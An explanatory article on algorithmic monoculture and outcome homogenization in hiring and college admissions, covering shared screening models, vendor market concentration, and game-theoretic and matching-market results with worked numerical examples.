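# Outcome homogenization when many firms rely on the same screening model

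## What happens when many firms share a screening model

Outcome homogenization occurs when the same people receive the same result from many decision-makers more often than they would if the decisions were independent. The term comes from research on screening, in which an employer, lender or college narrows a large pool of applicants to those it will seriously consider. Many organizations now leave much of this work to a screening model, a program that scores or ranks applicants, and many buy the model from a vendor with a long list of clients. A person who applies to ten firms may therefore be evaluated by the same model several times, and an error it makes about that person at one firm can recur at every other firm that uses it.

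*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defined algorithmic monoculture as the state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) widened the definition in *Picking on the Same Person* to include similar models, and introduced the term "outcome homogenization" for the effect they feared. The opposite state is polyculture, in which decision-makers judge applicants by different and at least partly independent methods. Independence matters because two programs with different names and owners can still turn away the same people.

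Even without shared software, hiring managers at different companies have often agreed about whom to interview, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, sometimes because the companies needed the same skills and sometimes because the managers held the same prejudices. But some firms were more biased than others. In one large experiment that the researchers cite, 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. Even two managers with the same bias might pick different people. When many firms use the same model, much of this variation disappears.

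### From application to offer

In hiring, for example, an applicant submits a résumé or a form, and may also record a video interview or play a set of test games. Software converts this material into measurements, such as years of experience or reaction times. The screening model combines the measurements into a score, which might estimate how closely the applicant resembles the firm's current staff in the same role.

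The employer then turns scores into decisions, usually with a threshold or a ranking. With a threshold, everyone who scores above it advances, however many there are. With a ranking, the employer takes a set number of applicants, such as the top twenty, so whether an applicant advances depends on who else applied. A recruiter reads the remaining applications, and the firm interviews some of those applicants and makes offers, which they accept or decline.

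Human review comes late in this sequence. *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report by Fuller, Raman and colleagues from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, reports that by the end of the 2010s a corporate job posting drew about 250 applications on average, and companies typically interviewed four to six people. A recruiter can reject someone the model recommended but has little time to look for people it didn't recommend. The score is less decisive in smaller pools. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which recruiters still short-listed applicants from the bottom half of a ranking 18% to 31% of the time.

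Systemic rejection means that a person fails the screen for every position, loan or place they applied for. Systemic exclusion means that a person has no job, loan or place once everyone has made and answered offers. Some papers use "systemic exclusion" for both. The number of people systemically rejected can change without changing the number systemically excluded, because the number of jobs stays the same whoever does the screening.

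Systemic rejection does not always involve a mistake. Someone who applies to work as a lawyer without having passed the bar exam should expect every firm to reject them.

### How much do the firms share?

In the strictest case, two employers use the same model, and it gives both the same score when the inputs are the same. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) bases its analysis on this case. Applying to the second employer doesn't get the applicant an independent score, but outcomes can still differ if the employers set different thresholds or weigh the score against other information.

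A vendor may instead fit a separate model for each client. The vendor pymetrics, which assesses people through online games, trained each client's model on that client's own employees but applied all the models to the same stored game results. One bad performance could therefore affect an applicant's every application to a pymetrics client for most of a year.

In the loosest form of sharing, different vendors' products have a common component, such as training data or a base model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks). Applicants cannot see this, and employers may not know about it either. College admissions offer a related case. In a 2021 analysis quoted by Bommasani and colleagues, Engler counted only five to ten prominent vendors of enrollment software and found their methods markedly similar.

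Firms that use identical models will repeat the same errors. When their models share only some components, such as training data or a base model, the extent to which they reject the same people has to be measured. Bommasani and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that models that share components will fail the same people more often. Their experiments supported it for training data and gave mixed results for base models.

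### Five employers, 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same five employers, and each employer's screen rejects 40% of them. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all five reject a given person is 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01, so about ten people fail every screen. If the five employers share one model and one threshold, the same 400 people fail every screen.

| Screens passed | Applicants, independent decisions | Applicants, one shared model |
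|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 400 |
| One | 77 | 0 |
| Two | 230 | 0 |
| Three | 346 | 0 |
| Four | 259 | 0 |
| All five | 78 | 600 |

The average applicant passes three screens in both columns, and each employer passes 600 of its 1,000 applications. An auditor who checked the firms one at a time would find no difference, because the columns differ in how the rejections are distributed across applicants. Detecting this requires following the same applicants from firm to firm.

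Partial sharing has an intermediate effect. If three of the five employers use one model and the other two each decide separately, an applicant has three independent chances instead of five, and 0.4³, or 6.4%, of applicants are rejected by all five employers.

The figure of about 1% is the independence baseline, the rate of systemic rejection expected if each decision-maker kept its own rejection rate but decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues measure homogenization as the observed rate divided by this baseline, so a value of 1 means no more shared failure than chance would produce. Here the ratio is about 39. They divide by the baseline because harsher or less accurate screens cause more people to be rejected everywhere even without sharing. But the ratio can rise while fewer people are shut out. If each employer rejected only 10%, the ratio under a shared model would be 10,000,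 while the number of people shut out would fall from 400 to 100.

A rate above the baseline also does not prove that a shared mistake caused it. For example, five employers that share nothing might each reject 70% of poorly qualified applicants and 10% of the rest. If half of the applicants are poorly qualified, each employer still rejects 40% overall, but 8.4% of applicants are rejected by all five, about eight times the baseline. This happens because the employers are all responding to real differences in qualifications. Correlated errors are only the mistakes that different decision-makers make about the same people. To show them, a researcher must know who was suited to the job, and hiring data rarely contain that. Bommasani and colleagues, whose 2026 study covers about four million applications, acknowledge that they had no outside measure of applicant quality.

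### Three different harms

The simplest harm is systemic exclusion, in which the same applicants are shut out. The harm can be severe, since long unemployment drains savings and damages health, and repeated rejection leads some people to stop looking for work. Whether monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion is disputed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which weighs three objections to monoculture, doubts that it does.

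A shared model can also lead firms to select weaker candidates overall, which harms the firms and whoever depends on their work. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen even when the shared model is more accurate than any one firm's own judgment. Detecting this loss requires knowing how good the selected candidates are, not just how many were rejected.

Sharing a model also creates a risk that every firm using it will fail at once when conditions change. A credit model that works well in a growing economy may misjudge borrowers in a recession, and every lender that relies on it will then make the same mistake. A vendor outage would also affect many firms at once. Bommasani and colleagues note that a long breakdown at HireVue, a large vendor of interviewing and assessment software, could delay hiring at thousands of employers. Data from ordinary years may not reveal this risk.

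These harms can occur separately. Take the 400 people whom the shared model rejects in the example. If they are unsuited to the work, the firms lose nothing and the rejections are not mistakes. If the model is wrong about them, but the other 600 are just as good and more than enough to fill the jobs, the firms still lose nothing, while 400 people suffer from the mistake. And a model that is right about all 1,000 applicants today may be badly wrong about the next 1,000.

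### The farming analogy

The word "monoculture" comes from agriculture, where a single pathogen can destroy a crop if one variety is planted over a wide area. The comparison was standard in computer security before it was applied to hiring and lending. Methods of credit assessment converged, and they failed together when the economy worsened. Citron and Pasquale, quoted by Kleinberg and Raghavan, likened them to a farming technology "vulnerable to one unanticipated bug".

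The analogy with farming rests on three assumptions. The first is that the danger comes from a rare outside shock, so that monoculture gives better results in normal years and a disaster in a bad one. Kleinberg and Raghavan's main point is that the normal years may be worse too. The second is that the loss is total. When blight kills a plant, no other plant gains, but when a model wrongly rejects one applicant, the job stays open for someone else. The third is that variety protects, because whatever kills one strain will spare the next. This may or may not be true of screening models from different makers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* warns against concluding from a quick comparison with farming that monoculture is bad. That seems right, because the analogy fits simultaneous failure well but the other two harms rather poorly.

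### How concentrated is the vendor market?

Bommasani and colleagues treat how common monoculture is in hiring as an open question, and the available figures are mostly counts of customers or software installations, not of applicants per model. The newest figures are in Jobscan's *Applicant Tracking System (ATS) Usage Report* (2026). In June 2026, Jobscan, which sells résumé tools to job seekers, inspected the careers pages of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. It detected an applicant tracking system, the software a firm uses to store and manage applications, at 487 of them. Workday supplied over 40% of the 500 and SuccessFactors 12%.

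Outside the largest firms, the market looks much less concentrated. Among 13,130 companies whose job postings Jobscan's users had scanned, Greenhouse had 19.0%, Workday 17.5%, Lever 15.6% and iCIMS 14.4%. These shares are rough, because the sample goes back to 2016 and depends on where Jobscan's customers applied. More importantly, they don't measure how many firms use the same screening model, since two firms can both run Workday with quite different filters, and two firms with different tracking systems can use the same outside assessment.

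Two older statistics are cited constantly in this literature, often in ways that no longer match their sources. The first, that HireVue serves over 60% of the Fortune 100, comes from UNLEASH's *Inside HireVue’s acquisition of Modern Hire* (2023), a May trade-press article that draws on an interview with HireVue's chief executive. The figure describes the combined customers of HireVue and Modern Hire, the vendor it bought. In a press release that week, HireVue (2023) put the combined share at "over half". HireVue (2025) still repeated the 60% figure, but its current customer page gives 40%.

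None of these numbers is a count of applicants whom a model scored. HireVue also sells video interviewing, scheduling and chat software, so a customer may not use a scoring model, and customers that do use one may use different ones. Bommasani and colleagues write that over 60% of the Fortune 100 use HireVue's algorithms, which is a stronger claim than the one in the article.

Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, an interview with the researchers behind the pymetrics study, credits the World Economic Forum with the statistic that over 90% of employers screen applicants by algorithm. The study itself applies the figure to US employers and cites Fuller and colleagues. Their survey, from January and February 2020, covered 2,275 senior leaders in the United States, Britain and Germany, all at firms with at least 50 employees. Of these, 63% said their firm used a recruitment management system (75% in the United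 States). The survey also found that 94% of employers used their system to filter or rank candidates for middle-skill jobs, and 92% for high-skill jobs. Since only 63% had such a system, the higher percentages must describe that group, so roughly 59% of all the firms surveyed used one to filter or rank candidates. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* more cautiously puts the US share at three-fourths.

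Many of the screening rules those employers reported were also simple. Almost half screened out any résumé with a gap of more than six months. A rule like that can shut the same person out of many firms even if none of them share a vendor, but the survey doesn't report how many firms do share one.

Even exact market shares would not show whether firms reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues observe that one vendor's models may reject quite different people, depending on how the vendor builds them, and that models from rival vendors may reject the same people.

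## Two firms deciding whether to use the same ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan modeled two firms and proved that each can gain by switching to a more accurate ranking, yet both end up hiring worse people than if neither had switched. The loss arises because the two firms now work from the same list and make the same errors. Firms can miss this loss because they usually judge a new screening model by whether it is more accurate than their current method.

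### The model

Each candidate has a true value, the benefit any firm would get from hiring them. The firms can't see these values, so they work from rankings that contain random errors. The number θ measures a ranking's accuracy. As θ grows, the ranking approaches the true order. A higher θ also gives a better top choice on average, even after someone removes a few candidates from the finished ranking.

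Two firms each hire one person, in random order. The first firm hires the top candidate on its ranking, and the second hires the highest candidate on its own ranking who is still available. Candidates accept any offer.

Before hiring starts, each firm chooses between a private ranking and a shared one from a single vendor. The shared ranking is more accurate, but both firms get the same list if they buy it. Private rankings are independent, so their errors are separate. Kleinberg and Raghavan call the private option a "human evaluator", though it could be any method that only one firm uses.

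In the model, social welfare is the total value of the people hired, which leaves out what a job is worth to the candidate. The two firms always fill both jobs, whichever rankings they use, so the model can show whether monoculture leads to worse hires but not whether it leaves more people without work.

### An example with three candidates

Suppose candidates A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Rankings of them follow the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors in which each pair in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. The factor is 0.50 for private rankings and 0.46 for the shared one, and a lower factor means fewer errors.

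For a private ranking, the correct order ABC has a weight of 1. ACB and BAC each have one pair in the wrong order and a weight of 0.5. BCA and CAB each have two wrong pairs and a weight of 0.25, and CBA, with all three pairs wrong, has a weight of 0.125. Dividing each weight by the total, 2.625, gives the probability of that order. A private ranking therefore puts A on top 57% of the time. The same calculation gives 60% for the shared ranking, a modest advantage.

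The expected value of each hire depends on which rankings the two firms use:

| First firm's ranking | Second firm's ranking | First hire | Second hire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Private | 1.429 | 1.054 | 2.483 |
| Private | Shared | 1.429 | 1.082 | 2.510 |
| Shared | Private | 1.472 | 1.029 | 2.501 |
| Shared | Shared | 1.472 | 1.000 | 2.472 |

Each firm has an even chance of going first, so its expected result is the average of the two positions:

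| | Rival ranks privately | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks privately | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 1.277 | 1.236 |

If the rival ranks privately, a firm's payoff is 1.277 with the shared ranking and 1.241 with a private one. If the rival uses the shared ranking, the firm's payoff is 1.236 with the shared ranking and 1.229 with a private one. Both firms therefore adopt the shared ranking and get 1.236 each, less than the 1.241 each would get if both ranked privately. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox in traffic, where a new road can lengthen everyone's journey because each driver has a reason to take it.

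The loss here is less than half of 1%, and firms lose only in a narrow range. With the private factor held at 0.50, if the shared factor is above about 0.468, the shared ranking is so little better that a firm whose rival uses it does better by staying private. If the shared factor is below about 0.450, the shared ranking is good enough that both firms gain by using it. Between those two values, both firms adopt the shared ranking and end up worse off, by at most about 0.8%.

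The best candidate, A, loses the most when both firms use the same ranking. A goes without a job 12.7% of the time, compared with 11.6% when both firms rank privately. B's chance of a job rises from 71.4% to 72.5%, and C's stays at about 40%.

### Why a fresh ranking helps the second firm

The shared ranking improves the first hire by 0.043 and worsens the second by 0.054. The second hire is worse because the second firm takes the runner-up from the list the first firm has already used, instead of consulting a new one.

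To separate this effect from accuracy, suppose both kinds of ranking have a factor of 0.50. The runner-up on a used list is worth 1.000 on average, and the highest-ranked remaining candidate on a fresh list is worth 1.054. The entire difference comes from cases where the first firm hires B. If it hires A or C, the used list and a fresh one are equally likely to put the remaining two candidates in the right order. If it hires B, a fresh ranking puts A above C 76% of the time, but the used one does so only 67% of the time. A list with B on top has already ranked A too low, which makes it more likely to have put A below C.

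Kleinberg and Raghavan describe the same choice for a committee with two jobs to fill. It can hire the top two people on its list, or it can hire the top one, meet again the next day and rank everyone else from scratch. In this example, meeting again helps, even though the new ranking is no more accurate than the old one.

### The theorem and its proof

The general result needs two conditions. Let π and σ be two independent rankings of equal accuracy, and let π₁ and π₂ be the values of the candidates that π puts first and second. Kleinberg and Raghavan call their first condition a preference for the first position:

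E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

In words, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is still worth more on average than its runner-up. This is equivalent to the second firm gaining on average from a fresh ranking. Suppose the first firm has hired the top candidate on σ. A second firm using π gets π₁ if the lists disagree about the top candidate and π₂ if they agree. A second firm that shares σ always gets σ₂, which is worth the same on average as π₂ whether or not the lists agree. The gain from using π therefore comes only from the cases where the lists disagree, and it equals the average of π₁ − π₂ in those cases multiplied by how often they occur.

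The other condition is a preference for weaker competition. It holds if a firm that hires second, using the less accurate kind of ranking, gets a better candidate on average when the first firm also used the less accurate kind. This usually makes sense, because a firm with a less accurate ranking is more likely to pass over the best candidate.

If both conditions hold, then for any level of private accuracy there is some higher level of shared accuracy at which each firm does strictly better with the shared ranking whatever its rival does, but the total value of the hires would be higher if both firms ranked privately.

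In the proof, first(P) and first(S) are the expected values of the first hire under a private and a shared ranking, respectively. Similarly, second(S,P) is the expected value of the second hire when the first firm used the shared ranking and the second used a private one, and the other combinations are written the same way.

If the rival ranks privately, the shared ranking is simply a more accurate list that is independent of the rival's. A firm does better with it in either position. Only the case in which the rival shares remains, and there a firm prefers to share if

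first(S) + second(S,S) > first(P) + second(S,P).

When the shared ranking is exactly as accurate as a private one, first(S) and first(P) are equal, and the preference for the first position makes second(S,S) smaller than second(S,P), so the firm prefers the private ranking. Once the shared ranking is almost perfect, the firm prefers to share it. Both sides of the inequality change smoothly as the shared ranking becomes more accurate, so they are equal at some accuracy in between.

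At the point where a firm is indifferent between the two rankings, the total value when both firms share equals first(P) + second(S,P). If both ranked privately, the total would be first(P) + second(P,P). The totals differ only in the second hire, and second(P,P) is larger because of the preference for weaker competition. Sharing therefore already lowers the pair's total at this point. A slight further increase in shared accuracy makes both firms strictly prefer to share, and if the increase is small enough, their total is still lower than it would be with private rankings.

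In the example, the indifference point is the factor of 0.468. The theorem guarantees a harmful range just beyond that point but doesn't establish how wide it is. A shared ranking that is far better than the private ones will benefit both firms, and Kleinberg and Raghavan state explicitly that monoculture doesn't always do harm.

A firm would have trouble discovering the harm itself. If it tested the shared ranking against its own method, the shared ranking would perform better, because the firm's choice doesn't change what its rival does. To see the loss, someone would have to compare a market in which both firms use the shared ranking with one in which neither does.

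### Which kinds of ranking show the effect

The Mallows model satisfies both conditions for any number of candidates and any set of values. But as Kleinberg and Raghavan point out, it ignores how far apart the candidates are in value. A Mallows ranking is as likely to swap two neighbors who differ enormously as two who are nearly equal, so choosing extreme values can make the modelled loss arbitrarily large.

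Random utility models avoid this problem. They add random noise to each candidate's true value and sort by the result, so candidates with similar values are easier to confuse. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, with three candidates, both conditions hold for Gaussian noise (the bell curve) and for Laplacian noise, which produces large errors more often. But with 15 candidates whose values come from a uniform distribution, Laplacian noise violates the preference for the first position, and a firm can do better by using its rival's list than an independent one of equal accuracy. Their paper left open whether the Gaussian result extends to larger pools.

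Sharing a ranking has no effect under the Plackett–Luce model, a well-known family of ranking models. The model fills each place from the top down by drawing at random from the remaining candidates, with better candidates more likely to be drawn. Once the first firm has hired someone, the next candidate on its ranking is a random draw from those who remain, and the top candidate on a fresh ranking of them would be drawn with the same probabilities. The second firm is no worse off for sharing, so every firm should use the most accurate ranking available.

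The preference for weaker competition can also fail. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with candidates worth 3, 2 and 0, whose scores are usually off by a moderate amount and occasionally by a huge one. A more accurate rival is no more likely to hire the best candidate, but it is more likely to hire the middle one instead of the worst. That helps the firm choosing second, because it can easily tell 3 from 0 but often confuses 3 with 2.

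So the effect depends on both the number and the pattern of a ranking's errors. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that a computer can check the conditions by simulation for any given values and noise. For a real screening model, someone would first need to know how its errors are distributed, which again requires measuring who was good at the job.

Assuming that private rankings are fully independent also favors them. In practice, hiring managers at different firms read the same grades and test scores. The more their errors overlap, the less a firm gains by using its own ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan leave this overlap to future work and mention standardized tests as one source of it.

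### How large can the loss get?

The largest percentage that Kleinberg and Raghavan report is about 4%. In that case, two firms choose among three candidates whose values come from a uniform distribution centered on zero, and the rankings have Gaussian noise. They also tried three firms and four candidates under the Mallows model, with values between 0 and 1. Each firm got about 0.551 when all three shared a ranking, compared with 0.552 when they ranked privately.

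These percentages depend heavily on where zero is set. If we subtract 1 from each value in the example of A, B and C, perhaps to account for wages, the candidates are worth 1, 0 and −1, and the firms face the same choice as before. But each firm's payoff now falls from 0.241 to 0.236, a loss of 2.4% rather than 0.5%. Kleinberg and Raghavan can also choose values that make the total positive under the best arrangement and negative when both firms share, and a percentage loss means little in such cases.

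If no candidate has a negative value, there is a general limit on how much is lost by letting firms choose freely. Economists measure this loss by the price of anarchy, which is the best total that any combination of choices could produce divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no firm would gain by changing its own choice alone. In the example, the best combination is for one firm to share and the other to rank privately, which gives an average total of 2.505. The firms end up with 2.472, so the price of anarchy is about 1.014.

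The price of anarchy is at most 2 in a much more general version of the model, which allows any number of firms and lets each choose from a menu of private and shared rankings of different kinds. The firms still hire in random order, and each hires one person, the highest available candidate on its list. In each ranking, for any two candidates and any two places, the better candidate must be at least as likely as the worse one to have the higher place, wherever the other candidates are ranked. Mallows rankings meet this requirement, and so do rankings with independent Gaussian or Laplacian noise.

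To see why the limit holds, suppose one firm in an equilibrium switched, alone, to the ranking it uses in the best combination of choices. Consider the person it would have hired under that combination. If that person is still available, the firm can expect to do at least as well as it would have done there. If not, another firm has already hired that person, so their value is part of the equilibrium total. The values that each firm would get from its hire by switching alone therefore add up to at least the best total minus the equilibrium total. But no firm gains by switching in equilibrium, so this sum can't be more than the equilibrium total. The equilibrium total must therefore be at least half of the best total.

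When firms choose their rankings freely, the total value of their hires can fall to nearly half of what is possible, though the known example is artificial. In it, many firms hire from a vast pool in which one candidate is worth 1, another is worth slightly less, and the rest are worth nothing. One shared ranking always puts the best candidate first and orders everyone else at random. Another puts both good candidates somewhere near the top, so the firms would hire both if they all used it. But any single firm does better with the first ranking, and when all of them use it, they almost certainly hire only one good candidate.

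Without the consistency requirement, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. Small departures from the requirement raise the limit only slightly. If the correct order of two candidates is always at least 90% as likely as the wrong one, the limit rises from 2 to about 2.23.

The limit of 2 is reassuring because it doesn't rise as more firms join the market. It also covers the loss from monoculture, since the comparison includes the case where every firm ranks privately. But it still allows firms to lose half the value of their hires. The evidence that the loss is small in ordinary cases comes from the worked examples, which involve only a handful of firms and candidates.

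Not every firm will necessarily adopt the shared ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan computed the best choices for five firms and six candidates when the firms hire in a known order. If the shared ranking is more accurate, the first firm should always use it. The best choices for the other four depend on the two accuracies, and each of the 16 possible patterns is best for some pair of accuracies. When the shared ranking is only slightly better, only the first firm uses it. Markets with many firms on both sides need a different model, which the next section describes.

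### When firms crowd around the same applicants

The second firm in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model knows that the first firm's hire is gone, so it moves down the list. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, which Raghavan later wrote with Brian Hedden, points out that under a shared ranking the runner-up at one firm may be the top remaining choice at the next, so rejection by one firm doesn't have to mean rejection by all. The paper also cautions that if firms pursue the same candidates at the same time, some of their searches may fail.

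In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, Jackie Baek, Hamsa Bastani and Shihan Chen take a shared model as given and study how firms should use its scores. An applicant's score is the probability of passing an interview. Each firm can interview only a fixed share of the applicants, and all firms choose simultaneously whom to interview. Firms make an offer to everyone who passes, and an applicant with several offers picks one at random. Every hire is worth the same to a firm, so only the number of hires matters.

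Suppose there are 1,000 applicants with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and two firms that can each interview 200. Interview results are perfectly correlated, so an applicant who passes at one firm would pass at the other. If both firms interview the 200 applicants with the highest scores, about 180 pass. Each of them receives two offers, and each firm hires about 90.

A firm can do better by interviewing applicants further down the ranking. If both firms interview the top applicant, each has at most a 50% chance of hiring that person, because the applicant may choose the other firm. A firm has a 60% chance of hiring an applicant with a score of 0.6 whom the other firm doesn't interview. In equilibrium, the firms divide the 400 applicants who score above 0.6, with no overlap, and make about 320 hires between them. Even if one firm gets the top half of that group, the other hires about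 140 people, more than the 90 it would hire by competing for the best applicants.

The number of applicants with no interview falls from 800 to 600, although both firms still use the same model and give each applicant the same score. Outcome homogenization therefore depends partly on how firms use a shared score. The improvement is limited, because the 400 applicants who get an interview get only one each.

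Some overlap returns when the firms can interview more people. If each firm can interview 350 people, one equilibrium has both firms interviewing everyone with a score above about 0.87, and only one firm interviewing each applicant between 0.43 and 0.87. That produces about 406 hires, compared with 289 if both firms interview the top 350. A central planner would avoid all overlap and get 455 hires. A single firm's best strategy might be to interview the top tenth of applicants and the third tenth, but skip the second tenth because its rivals are interviewing them.

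The gain from acting strategically is largest when there are many firms and each can interview few people. With N firms, strategic firms together hire up to N times as many people as naive ones as interview capacity shrinks toward zero, because naive firms all interview the same few people while strategic firms interview N different groups. With very many firms that can each interview 10% of the applicants, the gain is tenfold if interview results are independent, and a little over fivefold if they are perfectly correlated and scores are evenly spread. The price of anarchy stayed below 1.15 in all the cases that Baek and colleagues computed, so a planner could add little once firms take competition into account.

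A firm needs to know how many others are interviewing each applicant, but it can't learn this from the score. It could try to learn it from its own past offers, but Baek and colleagues calculate that this would take too long. Suppose interviews lead to a hire 10% of the time in one group of applicants and 15% of the time in another. To identify the better group with 90% confidence, a firm would need 162 interviews in each, and its rivals may be changing their own strategies in the meantime. Baek and colleagues conclude that the platform that supplies the scores would have to tell firms how much competition there is for each applicant. With that information, firms could reach an equilibrium quickly. If interview capacities are small, each firm only has to choose once, in turn.

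Differences between employers can also spread interviews across more applicants. If all applicants prefer one group of firms, and interview results are perfectly correlated, the less popular firms have no reason to interview anyone the popular firms are interviewing. They concentrate on applicants with lower scores instead, and more people get jobs than if all firms were equally attractive.

Some of these gains are probably too large to expect in practice. They are measured against firms that ignore their competitors completely, and the model allows only one round of interviews. A real firm whose offers are turned down can go back to the pool, which takes time but fills some of the empty jobs. Baek and colleagues acknowledge this and place real hiring somewhere between their single round and a process that continues until nobody can find a better match. They also note that treating all hires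 as equally valuable suits large intakes of junior staff better than a search for a senior executive. Because every firm in their model uses the shared scores, it can't show whether the firms would do better with separate ones.

A firm may also look further down a ranking to follow its competitors rather than avoid them. In a simulation in *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (2025), firms know which candidates are busy, and better candidates are more likely to be busy. An existing firm favors busy candidates near the top of a noisy ranking. As a result, the best candidate is free only about 25% of the time, while weak candidates are free about 90% of the time. Being busy is then strong evidence of quality, so another firm does better if it gives the ranking less weight and looks for busy candidates lower down. Firms that did this would depend less on the ranking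 but more on each other's choices, and they could still repeat the same mistakes.

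## Many firms, many applicants and a fixed number of places

In college admissions, both sides choose. Students apply to several colleges, each college has a limited number of places, and a student with several offers accepts only one. Kleinberg and Raghavan's two-firm theorem leaves out the applicants' choices, because it assumes that candidates take any job they are offered. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) includes applicants' preferences and allows any number of colleges or firms. In its model, when colleges or firms share an evaluation, the applicants who get in are usually weaker but go to places they like better. The number of applicants without a place stays the same.

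### How the model fills the places

Every applicant has a true value v, and all colleges would rank applicants by it if they could see it. Instead they see an estimate, v plus a random error. Under monoculture, all colleges see the same estimate, v + X. Under polyculture, the first college sees v + X₁, the second sees v + X₂, and so on, with independent errors. The errors come from the same distribution in both cases, so one college's own estimate is as accurate as the shared one. The colleges are equally large and have fewer places in total than there are applicants. Applicants rank the colleges at random, and all of them prefer a place anywhere to none.

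Peng and Garg assume that the market reaches a stable matching, in which no applicant and college would both prefer each other to what they have. When there are very many applicants, the result is the same as if each college made an offer to everyone whose estimate exceeded its cutoff, and applicants accepted the offer they liked best. At these cutoffs, the accepted offers exactly fill the places. Since no college is larger or more popular than another, they all have the same cutoff.

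If c₁ is the cutoff under monoculture, an applicant gets a place when

v + X > c₁.

If c₂ is the cutoff under polyculture and there are m colleges, an applicant gets a place when

v + max(X₁, …, Xₘ) > c₂.

Under monoculture, an applicant has one score, which has to clear the cutoff, while under polyculture an applicant has m scores and only the highest has to clear it. Because applicants have more chances under polyculture, the cutoff has to be higher, or more people would clear it than there are places.

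Peng and Garg illustrate this with 1,000 applicants, 25 firms and 500 openings, which could equally be 25 colleges with 20 places each. Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. If we treat the 1,000 applicants as a very large market, the cutoff comes to 0.50 under monoculture and about 0.96 under polyculture. The chances for four applicants are then as follows:

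| True value | Any place, shared estimate | Any place, separate estimates | First choice, shared estimate | First choice, separate estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 62% | 50% | 4% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 98% | 60% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 90% | over 99.9% | 90% | 44% |

### Why separate estimates select better applicants

With a shared estimate (monoculture), 125 of the 500 best applicants in this market get no place, and 125 weaker applicants take their places. With separate estimates (polyculture), only about 14 of the best 500 get no place. The average value of admitted applicants is 0.667 under monoculture and 0.749 under polyculture, and the highest possible average is 0.75.

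Peng and Garg prove that under polyculture, as the number of colleges grows, everyone above a certain true value becomes almost certain to get a place, and everyone below it almost certain not to. Under monoculture, adding colleges doesn't change who gets a place, because each applicant still has only one score. With enough colleges, colleges that use separate estimates therefore admit better applicants than colleges that share one, even if the shared estimate is much more accurate than any of the separate ones.

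This happens even though nobody pools or averages the separate estimates, because an applicant's best score is much more predictable than any single score. In the example, the largest of 25 errors is almost always close to the maximum of 0.5. Nearly everyone's best score is therefore their true value plus a little under 0.5, so ranking people by their best scores puts them in nearly the right order. Peng and Garg compare this to judging students by their best result on a long series of tests. If Bob is weaker than Alice but has a 25% chance of beating her on one test, his chance of having the better top score shrinks toward zero as they take more tests.

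The theorem requires errors whose maximum settles down in this way. Errors with an upper and lower limit qualify, and so do errors that follow a bell curve, though these need more colleges to produce the same effect. Like the two-firm theorem, this theorem assumes independent evaluations. But *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* points out that hiring managers share some biases. They tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent, and these errors would remain however many managers evaluated the same person.

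### When a single wild overestimate gets someone in

The first result reverses if colleges occasionally make enormous errors. Peng and Garg (2024) study colleges that estimate applicants' quality separately in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*. They prove that when the errors have a long tail, all applicants, from best to worst, approach the same chance of a place as the number of colleges grows.

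With many colleges and long-tailed errors, the cutoff rises so high that applicants clear it only if a college hugely overestimates them. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x, and a strong applicant needs an error of 100 to get into a given college. An applicant worth one point less needs an error of 101. Their chances of admission are 1% and 0.99%, so the difference in true value hardly matters. If errors instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the cutoff stays much lower. The strong applicant might need an error of 3, and the weaker one would then need 4, so the strong applicant is about 43 times as likely to get in.

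In the long-tailed case, a shared estimate would do better than separate ones, because one score with a moderate cutoff still contains some information about the applicant, while the highest of very many scores contains almost none.

Exponential errors lie between the two cases. In a simulation with exponential errors, 2,000 students and 1,000 places, adding colleges made little difference to who got in. Peng and Garg leave open exactly what happens in this middle range. Their two main results are otherwise more general than the 2023 theorem. Students can have any preferences, and colleges can differ in size as long as none has an outsized share of the places. The results also hold within a large group of colleges that agree on what makes a good student, even if other colleges want something else.

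The argument for variety therefore depends on what kind of mistakes screening models make, particularly how often they greatly overrate applicants. Under polyculture, an applicant whom most colleges underrate can still get into one that doesn't. But an applicant whom one college greatly overrates also gets in, and takes a place from someone else.

### First choices and extra applications

Under monoculture, everyone who gets a place gets their first choice, because an applicant whose shared score meets the cutoff at one college meets it at all of them and can choose among them. In the example, 500 people get their first choice with a shared estimate, compared with about 145 with separate estimates. The other 355 or so who get places under polyculture go to a college further down their list.

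Whether an individual is better off under monoculture depends on how good they are and how much risk they can bear. An applicant with a true value of 0.3 gains, since they would get no place under separate estimates. For an applicant with a value of 0.9, monoculture raises the chance of getting their first choice from 44% to 90%, but it also creates a 10% chance of ending up with nothing. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* points out that in hiring, someone with an offer from every firm may also be able to bargain for higher pay, though most research on such bargaining concerns people who already have a job.

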